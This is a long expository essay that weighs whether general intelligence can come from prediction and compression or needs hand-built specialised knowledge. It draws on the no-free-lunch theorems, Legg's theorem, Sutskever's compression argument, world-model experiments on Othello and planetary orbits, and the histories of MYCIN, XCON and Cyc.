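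The no-free-lunch theorems seem to support specialised systems most directly. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible ways of labelling examples with 0 or 1, every learner is right about exactly half of the examples it hasn't seen. Suppose, for example, that a learner has seen the labels of three objects and must guess the fourth. Half of the labellings that fit the first three give the fourth a 0 and half give it a 1, so every rule for guessing does equally well on average. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), people often cite such results to argue that there is no general-purpose algorithm and that each domain needs its own.

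The no free lunch theorem averages over all possible worlds, and almost all of them are noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that at most one bit string in 2^(k−1) has a program at least k bits shorter than itself, so at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. The labels in real datasets compress far better than random labels would. Solomonoff induction escapes the theorem because it gives more weight to structured worlds than to noisy ones.

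Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether structure carries over between domains. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images, and trained computer vision networks on them. Although the tables had no spatial structure for such networks to exploit, the researchers could prove guarantees that accounted for most of the networks' accuracy on new rows. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences with simple formulas, and even untrained language models with random weights favored such sequences. The researchers also found that choosing among many learning algorithms by testing them on held-out data causes little overfitting, because the penalty for choosing grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, much as in the mixture bound.

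Belot proves versions of no-free-lunch that don't involve an average. Any method for guessing the next bit can be right from some point on for only countably many infinite sequences, and it fails on uncountably many. This need not trouble someone who thinks the world is orderly, because there are only countably many computable sequences. Belot therefore also considers computable learners facing computable sequences, and finds that the sequences a learner masters still form a topologically negligible set. Such a set could still contain every sequence that nature produces.

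"The world is structured" is still an incomplete answer. Sterkenburg observes that every compressor has its own notion of simplicity. If neural networks favour data that some compression algorithm measures as simple, that is one bias, and researchers still have to find out which data it suits. The theorems rule out only a learner meant for every conceivable world. Whether medicine, law and plumbing share enough structure for a single learner is an empirical question, and tables and small photographs are a narrow sample for answering it.

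### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a simple computable predictor could be at least nearly universal. The predictor is allowed unlimited time, memory and data, and it counts as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

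Putnam's recipe turns any predictor into a sequence that the predictor never learns, and the program for that sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must be more complex than n, so the predictor must have a complexity of at least n, less a fixed constant.

Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a short program that looks for repetition will learn any sequence that repeats a random string of a million bits forever. But no short program can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity.

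Legg also found a limit on proof. Any consistent formal system of mathematics has a threshold, which Legg put at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices, beyond which it cannot prove that a given predictor has this power. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs and print the first predictor that qualified. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which the theorem rules out. Legg inferred that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

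This lends some support to the view that general intelligence needs a great deal of specific content. It rules out a small master algorithm that, given enough data, would learn every pattern up to a high level of complexity. Unlike Putnam's result, it also quantifies the limit, since a predictor must grow by about one bit for each extra bit of complexity in the patterns it is guaranteed to learn.

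But the content the theorem requires may not look like expertise. Legg also constructed a predictor close to the minimum size, and it contains no knowledge of medicine or grammar. Apart from a short fixed program, it contains little except a single number of about n bits, the count of programs up to length n that go on printing forever.

Legg showed that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate using fewer than 2^n steps to reach the nth symbol, for all large n. Only sequences that exceed this limit can force a predictor to be larger, and they are practically impossible to compute, so it is hard to see how they would turn up in a hospital's records. The short predictor is too slow to use, however, because it tries every program up to the length of the data so far. After only 100 symbols, that can take about 2^202 steps, or roughly 6 × 10^60. Legg notes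 that a version of the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time. This suggests, but does not prove, that a predictor that must answer within seconds has to be larger than one with more time.

Legg's theorem concerns the complexity of the predictor before it has seen any data, so knowledge it can learn from the sequence doesn't count towards the minimum complexity the theorem requires. A short training program can read terabytes of text and produce billions of weights full of specific content without contradicting it. Someone who favours general prediction can therefore agree that a capable system will contain an enormous amount of specific knowledge, and disagree only about whether people must add it one field at a time.

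## The argument from prediction to general intelligence, premise by premise

The guarantees for ideal predictors do not cover any system that people can build. Anyone who expects prediction to lead to general intelligence therefore needs an argument about learners that run on real computers. That argument has four premises:

1. Predicting broad data very well requires modelling the processes that produced it.
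2. A feasible learner trained only to predict will find such models, and will not stop at surface regularities.
3. Those models transfer to tasks outside the data.
4. A system can turn predictive skill into action.

The best-known versions of the argument come from Matt Mahoney, Marcus Hutter and Ilya Sutskever.

### Mahoney, Hutter and Sutskever

Answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as filling the gap in "Roses are ___". *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) used this similarity to connect compression with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney argued that ideal text compression is harder than winning the game, so a compression score could replace the game as a test for AI.

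Suppose half of all people name blue as their favourite colour, 30 percent name red and 20 percent name green, and the judge expects answers in those proportions. If a machine always says "blue", its answer has a surprisal of 1 bit, while people's answers average 1.49 bits, so on this question the machine looks more typical than a typical person. But it would be useless for compressing people's answers, because it gives "red" a probability of zero and so has no codeword for it. A crude strategy can therefore win the game without the true probabilities that optimal compression requires.

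In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney also argued in the other direction, from compression to conversation. A machine that could compute the probability P of any text could answer a question q by choosing each answer a with probability P(qa) / P(q). Its answers would then have the same distribution as a person's.

Hutter's AIXI extends the idea from conversation to action in any computable environment, but only with unlimited computing power. In *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, Franz (2015) concluded from this that if the theory is right and compression is the part that nobody can yet do efficiently, research should concentrate on building a general compressor.

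Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more concerned with why training a network to predict unlabelled data should help with a different task that the developer cares about, such as translation. In the 2023 talk "An Observation on Generalization", which *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* transcribes, Sutskever answered with a thought experiment about compressing two files together.

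Suppose a strong compressor needs 3 million bits for an English novel and 3 million for its French translation, but only 4 million for a single file containing both. The 2 million bits saved measure the structure that the texts share. If one file is instead a huge body of unlabelled text and the other a set of questions with correct answers, the saving measures how much the text helps with the questions. In 1999, Mahoney measured a modest saving of this kind when the program szip compressed Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd* to about 95 percent of the combined size of its two halves compressed separately.

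Sutskever says a learning algorithm has low regret if no other algorithm could have got much more help from the unlabelled data. The ideal is a compressor that always finds the shortest program for producing the combined file. Nobody can compute that ideal, but Sutskever suggests that training a large network is a miniature version of it, because a network is a circuit that can run small programs, and training is a search among such circuits.

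Low regret doesn't guarantee that the unlabelled data contained anything useful, since it might be random noise. Training also only loosely resembles an ideal search. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* reports a point from the discussion at the talk that the order of the data affects how a network trains but not Kolmogorov complexity. Sutskever conceded that the theory still needs "lots of waving of hands". It explains why a sufficiently good compressor would help with other tasks, but doesn't establish whether training produces one.

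### What a good score requires

Very little of a text's code length depends on understanding it. Suppose a good predictor can compress a 1,000-word page of about 5,500 characters to 1 bit per character, or about 5,500 bits in total. The sentence "The train left at 9:40 and took fifty minutes, so she arrived at 10:30" appears near the end. A predictor that can do the addition might give 10:30 a probability of 0.9, which uses 0.15 bits. One that has learned only that a clock time comes next might spread its probability evenly over 64 possible times, which uses 6 bits.

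The difference is 5.85 bits, or about 0.1 percent of the page's total. A developer would barely notice it in the overall score, although one predictor can do the sum and the other can't. This is why small differences in bits per character matter. If two predictors are equally good at spelling and common phrases, a gap of 0.01 bits per character adds up to 55 bits on this page, enough to account for nine inferences like the one about the train. The gap could also come from better guesses about names or punctuation, so the score alone doesn't show that the better predictor reasons.

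Better understanding cannot remove all of a model's remaining loss. Mahoney observes that if there are 1,000 equally likely ways to express an idea in a sentence, specifying which one the writer used takes about 10 bits, even for a reader who knows exactly what the writer meant. Nobody knows the true entropy of English, so nobody can say how much of a model's loss comes from ignorance and how much from the writer's choice of wording.

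The compressors of the 1990s show how far a program can get in predicting text without much understanding. Mahoney tested seven of them on *Alice in Wonderland*, reduced to 26 letters and the space. Guessing uniformly among these 27 characters requires 4.75 bits per character, and the best program needed 1.86. Experiments in which people bet on the next letter had put the entropy of such English at no more than 1.3 bits per character. The best program therefore achieved about 84 percent of the reduction from 4.75 to 1.3 bits.

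Mahoney also scrambled Hardy's novel by swapping letters within words, whole words, or phrases, in ways a program could reverse. The better compressors made more use of word order and meaning. But in the later *Rationale*, Mahoney wrote that none of the common compression methods modelled text beyond the level of words.

The first premise is easy to defend if "modelling the process" means producing the same predictions as the process, and much harder to defend if it means containing the same mechanism. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation. Both descriptions predict the same positions for a planet on an undisturbed orbit, but only Newton's law also predicts the path of a comet deflected by Jupiter or a stone falling off a roof. The premise therefore depends heavily on the breadth of the data, since a predictor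 of planets alone can do very well without a law of gravitation.

### Whether training finds the underlying process

Some simple processes, such as pseudorandom generators, produce data from which no feasible learner can work out the process. Most data isn't designed to hide its source, so researchers have to test whether a trained model has learned the process that produced it.

The best-known positive result comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small GPT model on lists of moves, with no picture of the board and no rules, and found a representation of the board in its activations. Altering this representation changed the model's predicted moves, so the model was using it. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reviews this work, similar findings for chess, and evidence that large language models represent space and time. It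 adds that these tasks are too complex to show which feature of the prediction problem produces the representations.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion using planetary orbits. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that from repeating the last position.

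The researchers then trained the network further, or fine-tuned it, to output the gravitational force on each planet. If the network had already learned Newtonian mechanics, a small amount of extra training should have been enough. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the positions, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its force predictions. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is the mass of one of the bodies. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

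Vafa and colleagues also gave three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the orbits of five simulated planets and the force at 10 of the 450 points on each orbit. The models' estimates of the force at the remaining points were mostly poor. This is weak evidence, because the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and the developers have since replaced all three models.

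Two replies in 2026 disputed the explanation for the orbit results. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) attribute the results to fine-tuning. They leave a trained network unchanged and fit one fixed linear formula, called a linear probe, to read a physical quantity from its activations. In tests outside the training range, this method recovered quantities including the inverse-square pattern of gravity, with correlations above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. When they repeated the orbit experiment, they found that fine-tuning made the network discard changing quantities such as speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass. That fits the strange formulas in the original study, since three of the five contain a mass but no distance.

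Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. The original version cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated words, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues supplied continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

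What the new network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, it learned something like Kepler's ellipses. A linear probe could recover the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the network learned something like Newton's forces, and the probe recovered the force (about 0.999) better than the ellipse's dimensions.

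The ellipses also gave the more accurate forecasts, because a long history averages out noise. Training for prediction therefore favoured Kepler's ellipses, and the researchers obtained Newton's laws by withholding information that would have improved the predictions. They chose a history of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects prediction alone to uncover physical law, at least from narrow data. It gives less support to the claim that predictors learn only surface regularities, since an ellipse is a compact and correct description of an orbit.

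A linear probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues raise this objection, and their results for Othello show why it matters. Their models nearly always predicted legal moves, but a model fine-tuned to draw the board often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. The model had kept enough of the position to predict the next move but had lost some of the rest.

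*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes a similar weakness in earlier work on Manhattan taxi routes, where predicting the next token well did not guarantee a coherent map of the streets.

Language models also seem to do some arithmetic without a single general procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes it to a "bag of heuristics" spread over many neurons, the network's small computing units. When a model adds 47 and 38, for example, one group of neurons might promote answers between 80 and 90 while another promotes answers ending in 5, together picking out 85. One neuron in the study promotes outputs such as "5", "05" and "005".

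If much of a language model works this way, a general training method has produced a large collection of narrow rules. The two routes would then be less distinct, although the developer would still not have to write the rules. The model would perform worse on inputs that no rule covers. Together, these studies support the view that training finds real structure, but they give little reason to expect it to find the simplest or most general structure.

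### Transfer to new tasks

The same Othello experiments provide some of the better evidence for transfer. Vafa and colleagues gave networks new tasks, such as identifying which player had more pieces on the board. On that task, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reached 75.4 percent accuracy when it started from random weights and 95.6 percent when it had first learned to predict moves. For identifying which half of the board held more black pieces, the figures were 85.5 and 96.5 percent. Learning to predict moves helped even though the model's representation of the board was incomplete. But the new tasks still concerned Othello, so the results show transfer only between closely related tasks.

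François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) objects to counting such successes without considering what the system needed to achieve them. Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. On this view skill is not intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by training a system on enough data. A student who passes an exam after memorising 10,000 old questions has shown less intelligence than one who passes after studying 50.

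By that standard, language models have needed a lot of experience. Mahoney estimates that a person who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening gets through about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime. Pretraining data runs to terabytes, at least a thousand times as much. The human genome is too small to make up the difference with inborn knowledge. Franz repeats a calculation that it holds at most about 715 megabytes, most of which has nothing to do with thinking. But people also learn from sight, touch and movement, so comparing language alone exaggerates how much less experience they need.

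The prequential code already covers part of Chollet's standard. It counts the losses during training and so rewards fast learning, whereas a perplexity score taken after training does not.

Researchers could apply the same accounting to a new task by giving a pretrained model the examples one at a time and adding up the surprisals. The total would be close to the quantity in Sutskever's thought experiment, the number of bits needed to encode one file when the other is already available. Chollet and Sutskever would then disagree mainly about whether to count the pretraining too. Someone assessing intelligence has good reason to count it, while an engineer who can reuse the model for thousands of tasks has much less reason to.

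Sutskever has also given important support to Chollet's side. In late 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was judging how well the models of the time transfer what they learn, which his talk had treated as depending on the quality of the compressor.

A philosophical essay in Glass Bead objects more broadly that theories equating general intelligence with prediction and compression are incoherent. It relies on David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that no inference can both go beyond what we have observed and guarantee its conclusion. Hume's argument does rule out a proof that past patterns will continue. But it applies equally to a physician who writes rules for an expert system from experience with past patients, so it gives no reason to prefer one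 route over the other.

### Knowing what follows and choosing what to do

Imitation is one of two ways to get actions out of a predictor. A model that can predict what an expert would write next can write it, without a separate step for choosing. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an earlier interview from 2023, Patel asked whether this limits a model to human performance. Sutskever replied that one could ask a sufficiently good network what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. The network would have to extrapolate beyond the people in its data, so his reply is only as strong as the case for transfer.

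The other way is to predict the consequences of each option and choose the best. This requires a search method as well as a goal. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 plans, too many to check one by one even with a perfect predictor.

Choosing good actions also requires predicting what those actions would cause. Suppose doctors give a powerful antibiotic only to their sickest patients, and 30 percent of those patients die, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. A perfect predictor of the hospital's records would predict more deaths after the drug. A system that used those predictions to choose treatments would withhold the drug from the people it helps. The predictions are correct only while doctors decide who gets the drug. Detailed records of how ill each patient was would remove much of the error, and so would data on the results of the system's own decisions.

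*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) is fairly optimistic about this problem. It argues that next-token training can teach a model to predict either actions or their consequences, depending on how the developer arranges the data, and that diverse text may teach some of both. But it adds that further training on records of interaction improves the predictions of consequences.

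Experiments in simulated control show that a system can act well while predicting poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied systems that learn an internal model of their surroundings, using simple tasks such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart. Two of these systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards when working from camera images even when their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, prediction accuracy did not correlate significantly with reward.

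The researchers then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 trained on reward and made it plan with its predictions alone. It did as well as before where the predictions were accurate. On the pendulum and the cart, with camera images as input, the predictions were very inaccurate, and performance fell sharply because the removed parts had been compensating for them.

These tasks are narrow, and a system can learn shortcuts for narrow tasks. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cite a formal argument by Richens and colleagues that any sufficiently general goal-directed agent must learn a model of its world. If that is right, general competence in action requires prediction. The argument from prediction to general intelligence needs the converse, that good prediction is enough for competent action. As stated, that premise is false, because a developer must also add a goal and a way of choosing actions, or else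 rely on imitation. Adding them could take little work if the predictor is good enough.

### A test of intelligence or a way to build it

Critics in early online debates accepted that an ideal compressor of Wikipedia would have to be intelligent, but denied that working on compressors was a good way to create intelligence. Random lists of words are harder to compress than grammatical but meaningless sentences, which are harder to compress than text that makes sense. A perfect compressor would have to use the meaning of the text. But the better of two existing compressors may be no closer to doing this, and improving one step by step may never produce a compressor that does.

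This objection is logically sound, and it fairly described compression at the time. Programmers improved their compressors by hand, and the easiest improvements had little to do with meaning. Mahoney didn't claim otherwise, and in the *Rationale* he answered the question of whether the benchmark would lead to AI with "That is not known."

Neural networks allowed the training program to use the prediction score directly. The imitation game gives one verdict per conversation, which provides almost no information about how to improve the machine. Prediction loss is computed for every token, and its gradient shows which small change to each weight would have reduced it. Such a measure can also be used to build an intelligent machine, provided that small improvements in prediction eventually lead to understanding instead of stopping at spelling and grammar.

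In his talk, Sutskever described a test of this using images, where prediction is easier to separate from the task of interest. In 2020 OpenAI trained networks on unlabeled pictures to predict the next pixel. It then froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to its activations to see whether they distinguished, say, cats from trucks. The better a network predicted pixels, the more accurate its classifier was. Fine-tuning the whole network instead of freezing it gave about 99 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

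On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, it nearly matched the best methods of the day for learning without labels. But it used a network of six billion parameters on images only 64 pixels wide, and Sutskever called it an expensive proof of concept. Compression was a way to learn about images, but other methods needed less compute.

Franz proposed a compression test that would be harder to pass by exploiting easy regularities. The tester collects the outputs of all programs up to a set length and running time, and scores a compressor by how much of the possible saving it achieves on each output. If a 1,000-bit output has a shortest program of 100 bits and the compressor finds one of 190, it scores 810/900, or 0.9. Once the average score is near 1, the tester allows longer programs. This rewards generality from the start, but the number of programs doubles with every added bit, so the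 test can cover only very simple patterns.

A test and a training method also require different amounts of data. Mahoney limited the benchmark to one gigabyte partly because a program given far more text could estimate a sentence's probability by counting how often it occurs, without learning grammar or meaning. Language model developers want as much good text as they can get, since more data usually makes a more useful system. A given loss on new text is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence after training on terabytes of text than after training on a gigabyte.

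## How expert systems work, and what happened when they were widened

The builders of an expert system ask specialists for the regularities that a general predictor has to discover in its data. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account by MYCIN's developers, uses the term "inference engine" for the part that applies the knowledge base to a case. The team later reused MYCIN's engine, without its medical rules, in EMYCIN, a tool for building other expert systems.

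### From a diagnosis back to a question

MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. An engine can apply such rules in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts from the known facts and derives whatever follows. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which starts from a goal and looks for rules that could establish it.

Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* explains how this produces a consultation. The engine begins with a single goal rule: if some organism requires therapy, list the drugs that might work and choose the best. To find out whether an organism requires therapy, the engine looks up the rules about that. One applies if the organism is causing significant disease. Under another rule, an organism is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can work out where a sample came from, so the program asks the physician.

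Each question therefore comes from a chain of rules that leads up to the goal. If an answer makes one condition of a rule false, the engine drops the rule and doesn't ask about its remaining conditions. It asks for laboratory results directly and tries to deduce them only if the physician doesn't know them. For matters of judgment, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, it tries its rules first.

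Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN stores a certainty factor with every conclusion. This is a number from −1 (disproved) to 1 (proved), with 0 for no evidence either way. One of Shortliffe's example rules gives evidence of strength 0.8 that an organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, if it is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic (it grows in the presence of oxygen). If the stain is certain (1.0), the shape fairly clear (0.8) and the aerobic growth more doubtful (0.6), the engine takes the lowest value, 0.6, as its certainty that all the conditions hold. It multiplies this by the rule's 0.8 to give the conclusion a certainty of 0.48.

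Several rules may support the same conclusion. If one contributes 0.6 and another 0.4, the engine doesn't add them, because sums could exceed 1. It lets the second piece of evidence close 40 percent of the gap that the first one left:

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76.

Taking them in the other order gives 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4), which is also 0.76.

The formula gives 0.76 whether or not the two pieces of evidence overlap. If both rules rely on the same microscope slide, the second adds little, and the right total may be barely above 0.6. The person writing the rules has to notice the overlap. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* describes the method's limits and recommends belief networks, which are similar but follow the laws of probability and can represent how one piece of evidence depends on another.

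Certainty also falls with each rule in a chain. If the 0.48 above feeds a rule of strength 0.7, the result is 0.336, and a further rule of strength 0.5 reduces it to 0.168. MYCIN treats a condition as false if its certainty is 0.2 or below, so the chain stops there. Its developers chose this threshold by trial. This does little harm in a program whose useful chains are short, but it would work poorly for reasoning from everyday knowledge through many uncertain steps.

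### MYCIN against physicians

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues reported a blinded test of MYCIN on meningitis cases. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions in random order, without knowing that any came from a computer.

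| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
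| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent. MYCIN's lead of two ratings over the best of them is too small to be meaningful, and the statistically significant difference was among all ten prescribers, including the student. But the test shows that a program with a few hundred rules could prescribe about as well as specialists in one difficult area. In all three cases where MYCIN did not get majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone and at least half of the evaluators preferred two drugs.

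Yu and colleagues attribute the result partly to MYCIN's knowledge base, which covered meningitis in more detail than most physicians know. The program also considered rare diseases every time. For example, it had a systematic way of using a week of headache before admission as a subtle clue to tuberculosis.

The ten cases all fell within the area the rules covered. In another consultation, for a child, Stanford physicians had started treatment but MYCIN had not recommended any, because its knowledge base contained nothing about infections at other sites in the body. In this typical example of brittleness, the program applied its rules correctly but had no rule to indicate that the case needed something else. A human meningitis specialist would at least know that children also get ear infections. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use.

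### Explanation by rules

A physician who didn't see the point of a question could type WHY. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains that the program then looked up the rule that needed the answer and the goal that the rule served. If the question was where a sample came from, the program could display the rule about sterile sites and state that the goal was to establish whether the organism was significant. A further WHY moved one step up the chain of reasoning, to whether the organism required therapy. HOW questions went down the chain, to the rules and data behind a conclusion.

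The rule on the screen is the one the engine is using, so the explanation always matches the computation. Most other ways of building a capable program lack this advantage. According to *Explanation as a Topic*, a survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for a computer consultant.

But MYCIN could explain only how it had used a rule, not why the rule was true. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give the example of a rule for prescribing carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic. The rule doesn't mention that the two drugs reinforce each other against a dangerous bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which a specialist would know but a novice wouldn't. Some rules came with a written justification and a reference to the medical literature. These helped human readers, but the engine couldn't use the text to work out when an exception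 was reasonable.

### XCON and the cost of keeping rules up to date

The best-known commercial success was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation began using in 1980 to check orders for its VAX computers. A customer's order might include a disk drive but omit its cable, or contain more equipment than the cabinet could hold. XCON found such problems and worked out a complete configuration. It saved the company about $40 million a year.

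By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and its maintainers were changing roughly half of them every year, or about 12 every working day. A new product could require changes to rules about power, cabling and space, including rules written by people who no longer worked on the system. Digital could easily afford this because each rule applied to many expensive orders.

A developer who wants to cover every field can't rely on such favourable economics. An expert system needs upkeep as well as initial interviews, and the cost of upkeep rises with the number of fields already covered. A hundred systems like XCON would need a hundred teams, unless they could share much of their knowledge. Douglas Lenat hoped to make that sharing possible.

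### The knowledge principle and the threshold

MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. DENDRAL succeeded because its developers gave it a great deal of knowledge about chemistry. Edward Feigenbaum, who started the project with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, concluded that a program performs at a high level mainly because of what it knows about its subject, and much less because of clever general methods of reasoning. This became known as the knowledge principle.

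In "On the Thresholds of Knowledge" (1991), Lenat and Feigenbaum also hypothesized that problem solvers need breadth, because in unexpected situations they have to fall back on more general knowledge or on analogies with distant subjects. An expert system has neither, so in one of Lenat's standard examples, a medical program told about the reddish spots on a rusty car diagnoses measles. On this view, the remedy is to give all such programs a common store of facts about things like cars and skin.

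Lenat had come to this view through two of his programs. The Automated Mathematician, from 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at the prime numbers, then stopped finding interesting concepts. His next program, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. It helped him win a national tournament for designing fleets of imaginary warships in 1981 and 1982, though he gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40 percent. EURISKO also eventually stopped making progress. Lenat concluded that people avoid getting stuck in this way because they can draw on a vast amount of everyday knowledge.

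Lenat predicted that learning would become easier as this stock grew. People understand a new fact by connecting it with what they already know, so a program that knows almost nothing can hardly learn from a book. People would first have to enter common sense by hand. Past some threshold, the program could read for itself and ask about what it didn't understand. Once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would do experiments. The economist Robin Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible.

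DENDRAL and MYCIN are good evidence that competence requires a lot of specific knowledge. They provide no evidence for a threshold beyond which a system can learn by reading, since neither came close to doing so. They also don't show that people must write the knowledge down, although there was no obvious alternative in the 1980s.

### How Cyc was built

In 1985, a year after the Cyc project began, Lenat planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by hand, one for each kind of article, and then to copy and adapt them to cover 30,000. He and two colleagues estimated that this would take about 150 person-years. The staff soon realised that encyclopedias leave out most of what a reader must already know, so they began encoding this missing knowledge. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half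 a table is not a table.

*The Cyc Knowledge Base* describes the result as a sea of assertions in a formal language called CycL. Even a simple sentence takes some thought to represent. A formula for "John gave Mary a book" could have slots for the giver, the recipient and the gift, but it would then have no slot for the time or place. Cyc's staff therefore gave each event its own name. One assertion records that John was the giver in event 123, another that Mary was the recipient, and anyone can add the date later. Many assertions hold only by default. The system can conclude that Pingu flies from the assertion that Pingu is a bird, then withdraw that conclusion when given the assertion that Pingu is a penguin.

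Some things that people know contradict each other. In everyday physics a moving cart stops when nobody pushes it, while in Newton's physics it keeps moving unless a force stops it. *Microtheories* explains how Cyc can hold both. Each microtheory is a collection of assertions that must be consistent with each other, but they may contradict assertions in other microtheories. Cyc can then use everyday physics for a question about furniture and Newton's physics for one about satellites. Microtheories can also represent different times, so "Socrates is alive" can be true in a microtheory for 420 BC and false in one for today.

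Cyc acquired microtheories only after it already had many assertions. By 2010 it had more than 20,000 microtheories, in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep. Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran reported that a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion.

The reasoning part of Cyc grew in a similar way. A general theorem prover can in principle use any assertion, but it has too many to choose from. If ten rules might apply at each step, a six-step argument has a million possible forms. *Cyc Architecture and API* describes hundreds of special-purpose modules alongside the general prover, each for one pattern of question. For example, a module for categories that exclude each other can quickly reject the claim that a particular dog is a cat. When Cyc failed to answer something in time, the staff would ask an expert for a shortcut and add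 it to the system.

There were about 20 such reasoners in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. In 2010 the company turned off the most general one because the system ran faster without it. The project had set out to replace isolated experts with a shared general system, but its inference engine had become a collection of experts.

### Forty years of Cyc

Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts Cyc's final size at about 30 million assertions, which took 2,000 person-years and cost $200 million. If a person-year is 2,000 hours, that averages about eight minutes and just under $7 per assertion. The time per assertion varied widely. Recording that Manitoba is a Canadian province is quick, while the staff estimated in the early years that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including testing.

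The expected date for learning by reading kept moving:

| Year | Forecast by Lenat or the Cyc team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Enough knowledge to learn by reading by 1995 | People continued to enter knowledge by hand |
| 1995 | Cyc to start learning on its own within ten years | In a 2006 test, about half of its translations from English were correct |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 15 million in 2015 |

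In *CYC-O*, an April 1994 interview in Wired, the interviewer noted that the number of rules supposedly needed for common sense had grown from one million to two million and then to four million. Lenat replied that the team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are", and that it had to add another 20 to 40 million items of common knowledge over the next decade.

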